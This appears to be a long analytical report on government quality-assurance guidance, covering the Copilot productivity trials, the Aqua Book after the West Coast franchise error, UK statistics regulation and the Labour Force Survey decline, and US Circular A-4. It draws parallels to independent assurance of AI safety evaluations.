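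The most useful example concerns a language model that helps civil servants write briefing notes for ministers. The evaluators randomly decide which staff get early access. Both groups record how many notes they write and how long they spend on them. An independent expert scores a random selection for accuracy and quality without knowing which notes involved AI. The evaluators also look for false information in the model's output and check whether any reached the finished notes. In the invented results, staff with the tool take 3 hours 15 minutes per note, compared with 4 hours 55 minutes for the others, and the quality scores are almost identical.

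This design measures both speed and quality because a tool can save time by making the work worse. The UK government also wants evaluators to look for unintended effects, such as staff trusting the tool too much, and to recruit enough people from smaller groups to detect whether the tool works less well for them. To find possible harms in advance, evaluators can hold a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which people assume the project has failed and suggest why.

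Another example contains a mistake. Grant officers use an AI system to flag possible fraud, and each arm of the trial assesses about 20,000 applications. Officers with the system reject 10% of applications and the others reject 5%, while appeals overturn the same share of rejections in both arms. The annex treats this equal share as a sign that the system did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications. But officers with the system rejected about 2,000 applications and the others about 1,000. If appeals overturned a tenth of the rejections in each arm, officers with the system would have wrongly rejected about 200 people and the others about 100. A department that copied this analysis could double its wrongful rejections and still report no increase.

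AI tools can also change during a trial, so the final result reflects a mixture of versions. The annex addresses this by splitting the evaluation into stages that match the tool's development. Evaluators run quick studies during small tests and pilots, and use the results to improve the tool or stop it. They do a full impact evaluation after the wider launch and repeat it if the tool or its setting changes substantially. At each stage they should name the AI model, explain how staff used it, and say how far the findings are likely to hold for later versions or more users.

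This advice lets a reader see which version a result applies to, though the result can still go out of date. It is also likely to stay useful longer than advice to use a particular benchmark, because random allocation works the same way however capable the model is.

### The Copilot trials

Three government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, show how far practice was from the annex's guidance. All three began in autumn 2024, and their organisers handed out licences before the annex was published, but they did have the main Magenta Book, whose principles the annex applies to AI.

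The Government Digital Service ran the largest trial, across 12 organisations, and reported the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took part in it and also published studies of their own staff. DBT's study is *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and DWP's is *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

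| | Cross-government | DBT | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Responses from users | 7,115 surveys | 300 diaries | 1,716 surveys |
| Comparison group | None | None for the diaries; five non-users in timed tasks | 2,535 non-users, not randomly allocated |
| Time data | Self-reported | Self-reported, plus a few timed tasks | Self-reported |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | Small savings on most tasks; no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes saved a day "across eight routine tasks" |

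The cross-government figure is the weakest. Near the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users to choose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. It took the midpoint of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. Nobody recorded how long any task took, with or without Copilot.

Respondents were also unusually keen users. Only 2% had never used Copilot, while about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. DBT's usage data offer a rough check on the result. Its licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save 26 minutes a day, they would have had to save about 23 minutes per action. That is possible for a summary of a long meeting, but unlikely for a typical email.

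The Government Digital Service warned readers to treat self-reported savings with care. But it was running the trial as part of a government drive to increase the use of AI, and it still put the 26 minutes at the top of its findings. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, then publicised the figure as "26 mins per day (almost 2 weeks per year) less time on admin", without saying in that statement that users had estimated it themselves.

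DBT's evaluators were more sceptical of their own data. They asked users to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. They counted time as lost if the user had thrown away the output or had only done the task because Copilot was available. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

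The department also watched and timed six Copilot users and five non-users doing short tasks, and had an analyst score the work without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
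| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few for firm conclusions, and differences in skill could explain some of the gaps. But the timed results contradict the diaries on data analysis, where users believed they were saving time. On slides, the diaries showed no time saving, while people in the timed sessions worked faster but produced much worse slides. A survey about time alone would not detect this fall in quality.

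DBT gave about 300 of its licences to randomly chosen staff so that the pilot would represent the department better. If it had also asked a random group of similar staff without licences the same questions about workload and output, it would have had a randomised trial. Instead it had 54 diaries from the randomly chosen users and no comparison group. The evaluation found no robust evidence that Copilot raised productivity, but the evaluators said they had collected little data on this. The finding is therefore not evidence that Copilot failed to raise productivity.

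DWP had the strongest design. Its analysts drew up a theory of change and, before collecting data, fixed their plan, including the 11 tests they would run and a correction for running so many. They surveyed a large group of non-users with similar grades and jobs. But DWP had given out licences first come, first served, often through managers or colleagues, and it had no data from before the trial.

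The result depends heavily on how the analysts adjusted for differences between the groups. Without adjustment, Copilot users saved 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, job and similar factors gave 11, and adding interest in AI raised the figure to 19. DWP argues that AI enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison hides some of the benefit. That may be true, but the surveys took place months into the trial, when using Copilot could already have changed people's interest in AI. Adjusting for something the tool has affected can add bias. The analysts did choose this adjustment in advance, so they did not pick it because it gave the largest number.

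The 19 minutes also isn't comparable with the cross-government figure of 26 minutes. DWP averaged the savings over eight tasks, and its estimates for single tasks included 26 minutes for searching and 25 for email, so the 19 minutes appears to be an average per task, not a daily total. Saving 19 minutes on each of the eight tasks would add up to more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour.

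None of the three trials met the annex's standard of random allocation with a baseline and an independent measure of quality. DWP came closest, with a theory of change, a fixed plan and a comparison group. Only DBT checked users' estimates against observed work. The cross-government trial had the most participants but the weakest basis for comparison. DWP collected its data after the annex appeared, and it thanked the Evaluation Task Force for "insight and guidance". This is consistent with major projects, where practice improved when the task force got involved, but one department's trial isn't enough to establish that the task force's advice made the difference.

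## The Aqua Book: guidance on checking analytical models

Many figures in business cases and policy evaluations come from analytical models, which are sets of calculations that turn data and assumptions into estimates. The Aqua Book is the UK government's guidance on checking these models. The government wrote it after a costly mistake over a railway.

In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that a company called First would run passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line between London and Scotland. Virgin, which already ran them, had bid against First and disputed the result. On 3 October the department cancelled the competition because it had found serious flaws in its own process.

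### The West Coast error

The Department for Transport asked Sam Laidlaw, an energy executive and a non-executive member of its board, to find out what had gone wrong. His *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) traces the problem to the size of a loan. A company that runs a rail franchise usually has little money of its own and may go bust in a recession. To reduce that risk, the department could require the company's owner to promise the company a loan, with a larger loan for a riskier bid.

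The department told bidders that it would set the loan in three steps:

1. Adjust each bidder's forecasts of revenue and costs where they looked unrealistic.
2. Run the adjusted forecasts through a model of 500 economic scenarios, and count how often the company went bust.
3. If that happened too often, add a larger and larger loan until the risk was acceptable. Officials set the limit at 4.4%, or 22 of the 500 scenarios.

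Officials had built the model to calibrate a clause that changed the company's payments when the economy did better or worse than expected. They made two technical mistakes when they reused it for loans.

The first mistake concerned inflation. The model converted cash figures to 2010 prices and gave its answer in 2010 prices, but officials read the answer as cash. If prices rise by 3% a year, a company that needs £100 million in 2010 prices will need £156 million in cash by 2025, so a £100 million loan would be far too small. Ernst & Young, the accountants who assisted Laidlaw, found that this mistake understated the loans by nearly 50%.

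The second concerned elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which rail revenue falls when national income falls by 1%. The model used 1.4, while the department had told bidders it would use 1.8 to adjust their forecasts. If a recession cut national income by 5%, revenue would fall by about 7% at the lower figure and 9% at the higher one. If the model had also used 1.8, some loans would have needed to be two to three times as large. With the loans the department actually requested, bidders could then have gone bust in about 30% of scenarios instead of 4.4%.

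A committee of officials then abandoned the published method. On 27 June 2012 it decided to ask First for an extra £140 million and Virgin for £40 million, although the calculation based on the technical adviser's recommendations put Virgin's loan at zero. None of the 14 people at the meeting mentioned the guidance the department had sent to bidders. The department would therefore have been open to legal challenge even if its model had been correct.

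Several people could have caught the modelling errors. The analysts who built the model seem to have thought that checking whether its results made sense was somebody else's job. Officials remembered internal reviews of the model, but Laidlaw found no record of them and no sign of an audit. Internal auditors considered examining the competition while it was under way, but officials objected that they lacked time and staff, and the auditors agreed to look for lessons once the department had announced a winner. A separate review team gave the competition a "green" rating in July without looking at how the department had set the loans. An internal paper, probably from January 2012, had even warned that a higher elasticity figure could require loans too large for bidders to provide.

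Laidlaw had attended the meeting at which a board committee approved the invitation to bid, so he was not a complete outsider. But the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), which drew on the same evidence, also found that the department had not followed its own guidance and had inadequate quality assurance.

The Department for Transport and four bidders lost months of work. The department told Parliament that it had to make a new deal with Virgin to keep the trains running. Laidlaw did not say whether another bidder would have won if the department had sized the loans correctly.

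### The Macpherson review

In October 2012 the heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to examine how departments checked their models. For HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), departments listed their "business-critical" models, meaning those that drove major funding decisions, that a department needed to carry out its plans, or that could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage if they contained an error.

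Departments and their attached public bodies found just under 500 models. The Department for Transport had the largest share, 16%. Nearly all the models had the basic checks of developer testing, review by a colleague and version control, but only about a third had been through an internal or external audit. Outsiders could scrutinise the outputs of about half, though departments had published few of the models themselves.

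The departments supplied these figures, and Macpherson's team did not judge whether each model had the checks it needed. The rail model suggests that the basic checks were weak evidence of quality. Officials remembered internal reviews of it, so a department could have listed it as checked by a colleague.

Macpherson recommended that each model have a single senior owner, that the head of each department confirm every year that suitable checks were in place, and that a working group spread good practice. That group wrote HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015).

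### How the Aqua Book works

The current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), whose new spelling stands for Analytical Quality Assurance. The Analysis Function is the body that leads the government's analysts. It divides responsibility for a piece of analysis between four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis, explains what it is for and accepts the result.
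- The analyst designs the analysis, carries it out and does the first checks.
- The assurer reviews those checks, does more if necessary and reports any errors.
- The approver confirms that the work has had enough checking.

The UK Health Security Agency's summary of the earlier edition listed only the commissioner, analyst and assurer, so the approver seems to be a later addition. One person may hold several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. In the rail competition, the project team acted as commissioner and the department's rail analysts built the model. No assurer was on record, and the committee that should have acted as approver set its own figures.

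All analysis needs some independent checking, but the amount depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it would do. A colleague's review may be enough for a simple calculation with little at stake, while a complex model behind a major decision may need an external audit. Reusing a model for a new purpose, as the transport officials did, requires new checks.

Those checks are verification, which means checking that the analysis does what its design says, and validation, which means checking that it suits its purpose. A model with no arithmetical errors can still fail validation. To verify the rail model, a reviewer could have traced one figure through the calculation and noticed that the inputs were in cash terms but the outputs were in 2010 prices. To validate it, the reviewer would have asked whether a model built to calibrate payments was suitable for setting loans.

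The commissioner and the analyst should also agree at the start how much uncertainty the decision can tolerate, and the analyst should then estimate the range of possible results. Analysts leave an audit trail by logging their data, assumptions and decisions, including who approved each assumption and why. They can also set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis without a review. This is a simple way to help prevent people from relying on an outdated analysis.

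The Aqua Book requires the analyst and assurer to be separate. Analysts should either follow much of its other advice or explain why they have not. The UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010 analysis*, which covers all analysis by or for government, also says analysts should follow the book.

### What auditors found

Departments reviewed their own progress in the summer of 2014, and *Review of quality assurance of government analytical models* (Macpherson, 2015) found that every department had improved. Outside auditors were less impressed in the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), for which they surveyed 17 departments and studied 12 models in four of those departments.

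The 17 departments had 962 business-critical models, almost twice the 2013 total, even though the new count excluded the attached public bodies counted in 2013. Some of the increase may reflect better records. Departments used at least six definitions of "business-critical". The auditors' findings on the main principles were mixed.

| Principle | Good practice | Poor practice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | The tax authority had a team that reviewed a sample of important models each year | In the work and pensions department, every second reviewer sat in the same team as the model's analysts |
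| Checks in proportion to the stakes | The business department expected its most important models to score at least 90% for quality assurance, and tracked the scores centrally | Some models in use did not meet their own department's standards |
| Stated uncertainty | The business department put expected losses on pandemic loans at £19.8 billion, within a range of £14.6 billion to £25.4 billion | Most models gave a single best estimate and tested only a few assumptions |
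| Audit trail | Many models had the documents that a new analyst would need | Some had no technical guide, assumptions log or assurance plan |
| Openness | All 17 departments kept a register of their models | Of 75 models sampled, 45 had no public information and only four had published details of their uncertainty |

The lack of independent checks mattered most. In one department's accounts for 2020–21, the auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models. Only colleagues within the modelling teams had reviewed the calculations. The department corrected the errors before publishing the accounts. Departments told the auditors that skilled reviewers were scarce, and some officials said that the people who commissioned models left too little time and money for checking.

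Modellers also said there was little demand for estimates of uncertainty, even from the Treasury's spending teams. Analysts have little reason to follow guidance on giving a range if their readers want a single number.

It is hard to tell how much the Aqua Book improved practice, because the audit's twelve models cannot represent all 962 and nobody had done a comparable outside audit before 2015. But the audit shows that serious lapses continued six years after the book was published.

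One likely reason is that nobody was clearly in charge of the book. The Treasury published it but did not consider itself responsible for maintaining it. The working group that wrote it told the auditors that it was not responsible for deciding on a revision and had no capacity for the extra work. The Treasury required departments to follow the Green Book to get large investments approved, but did not require them to follow the Aqua Book. The Analysis Function wanted £4.9 million for 2021–22, partly to improve modelling, but its budget stayed at £1.3 million. The Function also had no routine way to find out whether departments were checking their models.

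The new edition appeared ten years after the first and three years after the audit. *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Actuary's Department, says "there was a lot to update". When the first edition came out, government analysts mostly used spreadsheets and proprietary software. The new one adds advice on AI and other models whose workings are hard to inspect, such as having subject experts test the outputs and watching for a decline in performance as conditions change. The old principles still held, so the delay left a gap in the guidance but did not make it a clear case of fossilisation. The gap could easily recur, because *The Aqua Book* (2025), a web page from the Government Analysis Function, names the owner as "a cross-government quality assurance working group", and a group of that kind had no capacity for a revision in 2021.

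Errors have also continued. The Department for Education developed a tool that departments use to rate their own quality assurance, yet its own checks missed an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25. It then commissioned and published an independent review. This was good practice, and the new edition cites it as an example of openness, but it does not make up for the failure of the original checks.

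### The four roles in an AI company

An AI safety evaluation is also analysis that informs a decision, so the same four roles can apply. For example, a company might test whether its new AI model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and use the result to decide whether to release the model.

| Role | Who could fill it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The executive who decides on the release | Set the question and say how much uncertainty is acceptable |
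| Analyst | The company's evaluation team | Design the test, handle elicitation, run the test and score the results |
| Assurer | Someone outside that team with access to its transcripts, scoring code and raw results | Look for scoring errors, repeat some of the runs and ask whether the test measures the danger |
| Approver | A senior safety official or committee | Confirm that the checking was adequate before the executive decides |

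Every test has someone in the first two roles, because somebody has to order it and somebody has to run it. A company also needs someone to sign off a release, though that may be the executive who ordered the test. The assurer's role is probably the one most often left empty, because a company can produce a result and act on it without an assurer. Government departments struggled to fill the role even though they had written guidance and could borrow reviewers from one another. An AI company has fewer people who understand its tests, and rivals may be close to releasing their own models.

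Hiring an outside tester does not necessarily solve the problem. METR ran its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made it a second analyst. An assurer would have checked how OpenAI produced the benchmark scores it gave METR. An outside group that reviews a company's own risk report is closer to being an assurer.

The Aqua Book's rule on independence would also be too weak for a company, because the assurer must be independent of the analyst but may still answer to the commissioner. In government, the National Audit Office also checks models from outside, and it found errors that modelling teams had missed. In a company, an assurer who had no part in the test might still report to the executive who wants to release the AI model. Even the transport officials, who had no commercial stake in who won the West Coast franchise, told Laidlaw's team that they had felt inhibited about raising serious risks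 with their superiors.

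## The UK Code of Practice for Statistics: guidance policed by a regulator

When auditors examined government models in 2022, no central body was routinely checking whether departments followed the Aqua Book. Official statistics have much closer oversight. By law, a named body is responsible for their code of practice, and a regulator inspects statistics against it and can take away a public badge of quality. Yet the response rate for Britain's main employment survey fell for a decade while its figures kept the badge, and the survey's own producer eventually withdrew the figures.

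### The law and the code

The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* required the UK Statistics Authority, an independent board, to publish a code of practice. The Authority oversees both the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces many of the country's main economic and population figures, and the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which judges the statistics of ONS and other public bodies.

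The Act requires any body whose statistics carry the badge to keep following the code. It also rules out legal action over a breach, so the main sanction is losing the badge. The Authority can suggest that a minister submit a set of statistics for assessment, and a minister who refuses must tell Parliament why.

The Office for Statistics Regulation published the current edition of its *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) on 30 October 2025. Its three principles are trustworthiness, quality and value. For an unemployment figure, trustworthiness means statisticians calculate and publish it without political influence. Quality means they use suitable data and sound methods, and explain how uncertain the result is. Value means the figure answers questions people have, in a form they can understand.

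The new edition kept those principles. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's summary of the changes, *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0*, the edition replaced the 14 more detailed principles with ten and required producers to publish a statement of how they comply. It also added standards for how ministers, special advisers and press officers use figures in public.

The code leaves a lot to judgement. Producers must check that their statistics are representative and of "suitable quality", and estimate error and bias where they can. But the code sets no minimum response rate for surveys.

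### How statistics gain and lose the badge

Statistics that pass an assessment become "accredited official statistics". The process has four main steps:

1. The responsible minister asks for an assessment. For ONS figures, the National Statistician does so.
2. OSR collects evidence from the statisticians and from people who use the figures.
3. It publishes a report on the strengths and weaknesses it found, and sets requirements for the producer to meet.
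4. It grants the badge if the statistics comply with the code, and reassesses them later.

*Suspension and cancellation of accreditation*, from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), explains how statistics lose their accreditation. The process starts when the producer reports a serious problem or OSR finds one. OSR gathers evidence, and its head decides. If the producer can probably fix the fault within 12 months, OSR suspends the accreditation and lists what has to change. Otherwise it cancels the accreditation, and the producer has to apply again from the beginning. OSR publishes the letters in which it and the producer agree the suspension or cancellation, so users can read the reasons.

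According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Findings of the 2009 assessment programme*, "several hundred" statistics inherited the badge before anyone had assessed them under this system. All were due for assessment between 2009 and 2012.

Accredited statistics can still be unreliable. In February 2026 OSR suspended the accreditation of Scotland's breast cancer screening statistics because data faults had affected every release since 2015/16. In September 2024 it cancelled the accreditation of the 2021 census figures on gender identity in England and Wales because of uncertainty about people's answers to the question. Both sets of figures were already in public use when OSR acted, the Scottish ones for about ten years.

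### The Labour Force Survey

ONS uses the Labour Force Survey to estimate how many people are working, looking for work or doing neither. It interviews each household five times, at three-month intervals. The Bank of England uses the results when it sets interest rates.

The response rate fell from 47.9% in the summer of 2013 to 14.6% in the summer of 2023, as Siddiq (2024), in *Labour Force Survey*, told Parliament on behalf of the Treasury. With fewer answers, the estimates become less precise, but ONS can make up for that by approaching more households. Bias is harder to fix, because people who don't answer may differ from those who do. Before any correction, the error in the employment rate is

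bias = (1 − r) × (E_respondents − E_non-respondents)

where r is the response rate and E is the employment rate of each group. Suppose that 75% of respondents and 77% of non-respondents have jobs. The survey would understate employment by 1.0 percentage points at the 2013 response rate and by 1.7 points at the 2023 rate. Approaching twice as many households would not reduce either error. ONS gives some answers more weight so that the sample matches the population by characteristics such as age, but this corrects the bias only as far as those characteristics explain who has a job.

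The pandemic made the problem worse. ONS stopped interviewing people at home and relied on telephone interviews, which lowered the response rate and changed who answered. ONS enlarged the sample to compensate, then removed this "COVID boost" in 2023.

*Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* (Devereux, 2025) traced that decision to a budgeting mistake. ONS had underspent in 2021–22, so it let some teams plan to spend more than their budgets the following year. They spent so much that ONS had to make cuts during the year, and it applied them across the organisation, including to survey teams that had not overspent. ONS could then afford fewer interviewers and dropped the boost, and the survey failed almost immediately.

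On 23 October 2023 ONS announced that it would replace the survey's figures with experimental estimates from other sources. The next day it published only three numbers, for employment, unemployment and inactivity, with no breakdown by group. ONS resumed the usual figures in February 2024, but without accreditation. Statistics that depended on the survey, or on the Annual Population Survey, which ONS builds partly from it, also lost their accreditation. The Office for Statistics Regulation named 14 of them in *OSR's statement on the Labour Force Survey derived estimates*.

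ONS then returned to interviewing people at home, paid respondents more, recruited interviewers and restored the boost. The number of responses, including some carried forward from earlier interviews, had fallen from about 84,000 in late 2019 to 44,000 in the summer of 2023. By early 2026 it was back to 80,000, according to ONS. But part of that recovery came from approaching more households, and the response rate in Great Britain was still only 25.1%. The larger number of responses has restored most of the survey's precision, but the low response rate leaves it less protected against bias than it was before.

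Tax records suggest the bias has nevertheless shrunk. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) linked survey answers to employers' payroll returns and adjusted the survey weights to match. The adjustment raised the estimated employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points but made little difference throughout 2025. They describe the method as a proof of concept, and ONS has not revised its official figures.

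The recovery has also made changes over time harder to interpret. If the survey starts to reach workers it used to miss, measured employment rises even if nobody has found a job. In October 2026 the survey showed a rise of 314,000 employees over the year, while payroll records showed a fall of 92,000 (EconoTimes, *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily*, 2026). A month later the Labour MP Curtis complained in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* (2026) that ministers were getting blame and credit for changes in unemployment that might not have happened.

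ONS plans to replace the survey with a mainly online one. For now it runs both, which strains its staff. In May 2026 it assigned interviewers to the wrong survey and missed about 1,200 telephone interviews before it corrected the mistake in June, according to HRreview's *Jobs data reliability questioned after ONS survey mistake*. ONS found that the mistake had little effect on the headline rates. In July it judged the new survey not yet ready. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) gives November 2027 as the date for the switch if the evidence supports it.

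In August 2026 ONS told OSR that it would not try to regain accreditation for figures from the old survey, because it wanted to concentrate on the new one. OSR responded by cancelling the suspended accreditations. *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, the letter from OSR's head, lists 20 sets of statistics. Only seven are from ONS. The others come from UK departments and public bodies in Scotland and Wales, and cover subjects including trade union membership and the use of Welsh.

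The badge is meant to signal quality, yet the figures kept it while response to the survey collapsed, and it went from suspended to cancelled after the survey had improved. Humpherson said in a letter that the cancellations did not reflect concern about the quality of the statistics, but few users will read it. Some of the suspensions had also lasted more than two years, although OSR's process is designed around 12 months.

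### Why oversight did not prevent the decline

Some of the decline was beyond anyone's control in Britain, since household surveys in comparable countries have also lost respondents for many years and a code cannot make people respond. But Devereux, who interviewed most of ONS's senior staff and met 150 others in groups, concluded that most of the problems with its core economic statistics were "the consequence of ONS's own performance". Leaders had favoured new projects over routine production, spread cuts around instead of dropping less important work, and resisted bad news. When staff raised warnings, some leaders had accused them of lacking accountability.

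The code depended on those same leaders. Under the 2025 edition, statisticians should report inadequate funding to senior managers and take serious concerns about compliance to OSR. Reporting to managers achieves little if they don't want to listen, and going to OSR requires staff to bypass them.

OSR did raise concerns. Humpherson told MPs that he had taken them to a committee of the Authority's board, which urged him to press harder and passed them on to ONS (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He also accepted that OSR was responsible for making sure producers did what it required. OSR started to set specific requirements with deadlines only in early 2023, after realising that "the super tanker of ONS was not turning round quickly enough". By then, survey response had been falling for about ten years.

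The board did not always have the information it needed. A poll at an event for ONS's senior managers found that many felt anxious and unsafe. ONS then commissioned a report, which found in March 2023 that staff widely saw ONS's decision-making system as ineffective. Robert Chote, who chaired the board, learned of the report around May 2024 from a conversation with staff. ONS gave it to him when he asked, but told him that the situation had since changed.

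A shared board may also have made OSR slower to criticise ONS in public, though none of the evidence shows that it did. OSR seems to have been willing to act against ONS by 2025. It suspended the accreditation of the household wealth figures because of falling survey response and a lack of investment, while the government was already investigating ONS over its labour market data.

Losing accreditation is a weak sanction when users have no good substitute for the statistic. The Bank of England still needs an unemployment rate, accredited or not. The loss may have helped ONS's managers justify spending more on interviewers, but the embarrassment of having no usable figures would have helped too, and the two happened too close together to separate their effects.

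There is little sign that the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) exposed the failure sooner than ONS would have done alone. ONS withdrew the estimates, and OSR announced its review after the replacements had appeared. OSR's *Quality under challenge* lists the removal of accreditation among its own interventions, but Humpherson's letter to another producer, *Suspension of accredited official statistics status from Labour Force Survey-based estimates*, called it "ONS's decision". Reuters' *UK regulator suspends official status for some regional labour data* reported that ONS also asked for the suspension of the Annual Population Survey's accreditation. The falling response rate was already publicly known. On the day ONS published its three replacement numbers, the Institute for Employment Studies' *October Labour Market Statistics* noted that the problems had "been building for some time".

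OSR was more useful after the failure. It made sure that other producers' statistics lost their badges too, so that someone reading about Welsh qualifications would know the problem affected those figures. In February 2025 it also made 12 recommendations on the two surveys, and its *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* found in April 2026 that ONS had fully met four and partly met the rest.

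A numerical threshold might have forced an earlier decision. If the code had required a public review whenever the response rate fell below, for example, 30%, ONS and OSR would have had to explain why the figures were still good enough. The threshold would have been somewhat arbitrary, and a survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. But it would have triggered a review without anyone first having to decide that the problem was serious enough. METR's 16-hour limit on reliable measurements similarly gave it a reason, independent of anyone's opinion of the model, to distrust GPT-5.6 Sol's 71-hour result.

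### Protection from political pressure

Devereux did not blame the survey's failure on ministers. The code's most precise rules, however, are about keeping politicians away from the figures.

Producers must publish a calendar of releases for the next 12 months and, where possible, give the exact date and time four weeks ahead. They normally publish at 9.30am on a weekday. The department's chief statistician must agree to any change of date, and the department must explain it publicly. A minister would therefore have to act publicly to delay bad unemployment figures until after an election. The chief statistician, not the minister, approves methods, content and timing, and statisticians must keep ministers' comments out of the release itself.

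Before publication, only people who need to work on or check the figures may see them, and the producer must keep a list of their names. This makes leaks easier to trace and gives officials less time to prepare a favourable account of the numbers or ask for changes to them.

This protection has a large gap. The Act bars the code from dealing with "pre-release access", which means letting people see the final figures before the public does. Ministers, who have the most to gain from early access, set the rules on who gets it after consulting the Authority. The Scottish Parliament tightened the rules in 2021. With narrow exceptions, Scottish ministers can no longer allow early access to figures on Scotland's economic output or retail sales, and the limit for other economic statistics is one working day.

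AI safety evaluators have weaker protection. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and even the US government's AI testing centre faces limits on what it can publish. Announcing a publication date before testing begins would make any delay visible, and publishing a list of everyone who saw the draft would show who could have influenced it. Neither step would require a new law, and OSR already runs a scheme for organisations outside government to follow the code's principles voluntarily.

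### Greece and the European code

European Union countries agreed a similar code in 2005, after Greece admitted to understating its deficits in the years around its entry to the euro. Governments assessed their own compliance, and statisticians from other countries then reviewed that compliance. But Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, had little power to inspect the accounts behind a government's figures.

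In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government raised the reported deficit for 2008 from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP, and the forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%. The final figure for 2009 was above 15%. In January 2010 the European Commission reported that Greece's deficit statistics were open to political pressure. The code already called for independence from politicians, but Greece had been able to sign up to it without changing how its officials produced the numbers.

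The EU gave Eurostat wider access to public accounts in 2010, and in 2011 it introduced fines for governments that misrepresent their deficits. In 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. Peer reviews continued, and *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), an article marking the code's twentieth anniversary, credits them with helping to "maintain confidence in official data". Reviewers can suggest improvements to a statistics office, but they are poorly placed to catch a finance ministry that is hiding debts, so access to accounts mattered more in a case like Greece's.

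These powers did less to protect Andreas Georgiou, who corrected the Greek figures. He took over the statistics office in 2010 and produced the 2009 deficit estimate that Eurostat accepted. Greek prosecutors pursued him for years. In 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for not getting his office's board to approve the estimate, although the European code makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for such decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair hearing.

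## Circular A-4: American guidance on regulatory analysis

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, issues Circular A-4, the US guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. A new president can therefore replace it, whereas the British and European statistics codes try to limit politicians' influence over statistics. In January 2025 President Trump told OMB to revoke a revision that was just over a year old and reinstate the 2003 version.

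That guidance is Circular A-4. It covers regulations that federal agencies write, such as limits on air pollution or safety rules for trucks.

### What agencies have to show

Under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1993, an agency should issue a regulation only if it has good reason to think that the benefits "justify its costs". Circular A-4 explains how to do the analysis. For a limit on pollution from factories, the agency would have to cover four main elements:

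- **Need.** It explains why the market and existing laws fail to deal with the pollution.
- **Baseline.** It estimates what would happen without the new limit, allowing for other rules that are about to take effect.
- **Alternatives.** It considers other options, such as a looser limit or a tax on emissions.
- **Benefits and costs.** It estimates both against the baseline, in money where possible.

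The requirements are strictest for rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. For rules above $1 billion a year, the agency must also formally analyse uncertainty by estimating how likely different results are.

Ellig (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives an example of what goes wrong when an agency skips the early steps. The Department of Agriculture wanted to inspect catfish processing plants, although its own risk assessment had found only one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that might have come from catfish. Its analysts assumed that catfish carried salmonella as often as chicken does, then predicted that inspections would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish.

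The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, enforces the circular. An agency sends OIRA its draft rule and analysis before publishing them, and OIRA can return the draft if the analysis is poor, much as the UK Treasury can refuse money to a department that ignores the Green Book.

OIRA's power has limits. It did not review about 90% of the 14,795 regulations that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013, most of which were minor. It is also in a weak position when the White House wants a rule, because the agency knows the president's staff will not let OIRA block it.

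### How well agencies followed the guidance

Several researchers have scored agencies' analyses. Hahn and Dudley's *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007) studied Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analyses from before Circular A-4, so it used earlier executive orders and OMB guidelines as its standard. Fraas and Lutter's *The Challenges of Improving the Economic Analysis of Pending Regulations* (2010) tested large EPA rules against the circular. Ellig's "report card" covered many agencies and took its criteria from the circular and Clinton's order.

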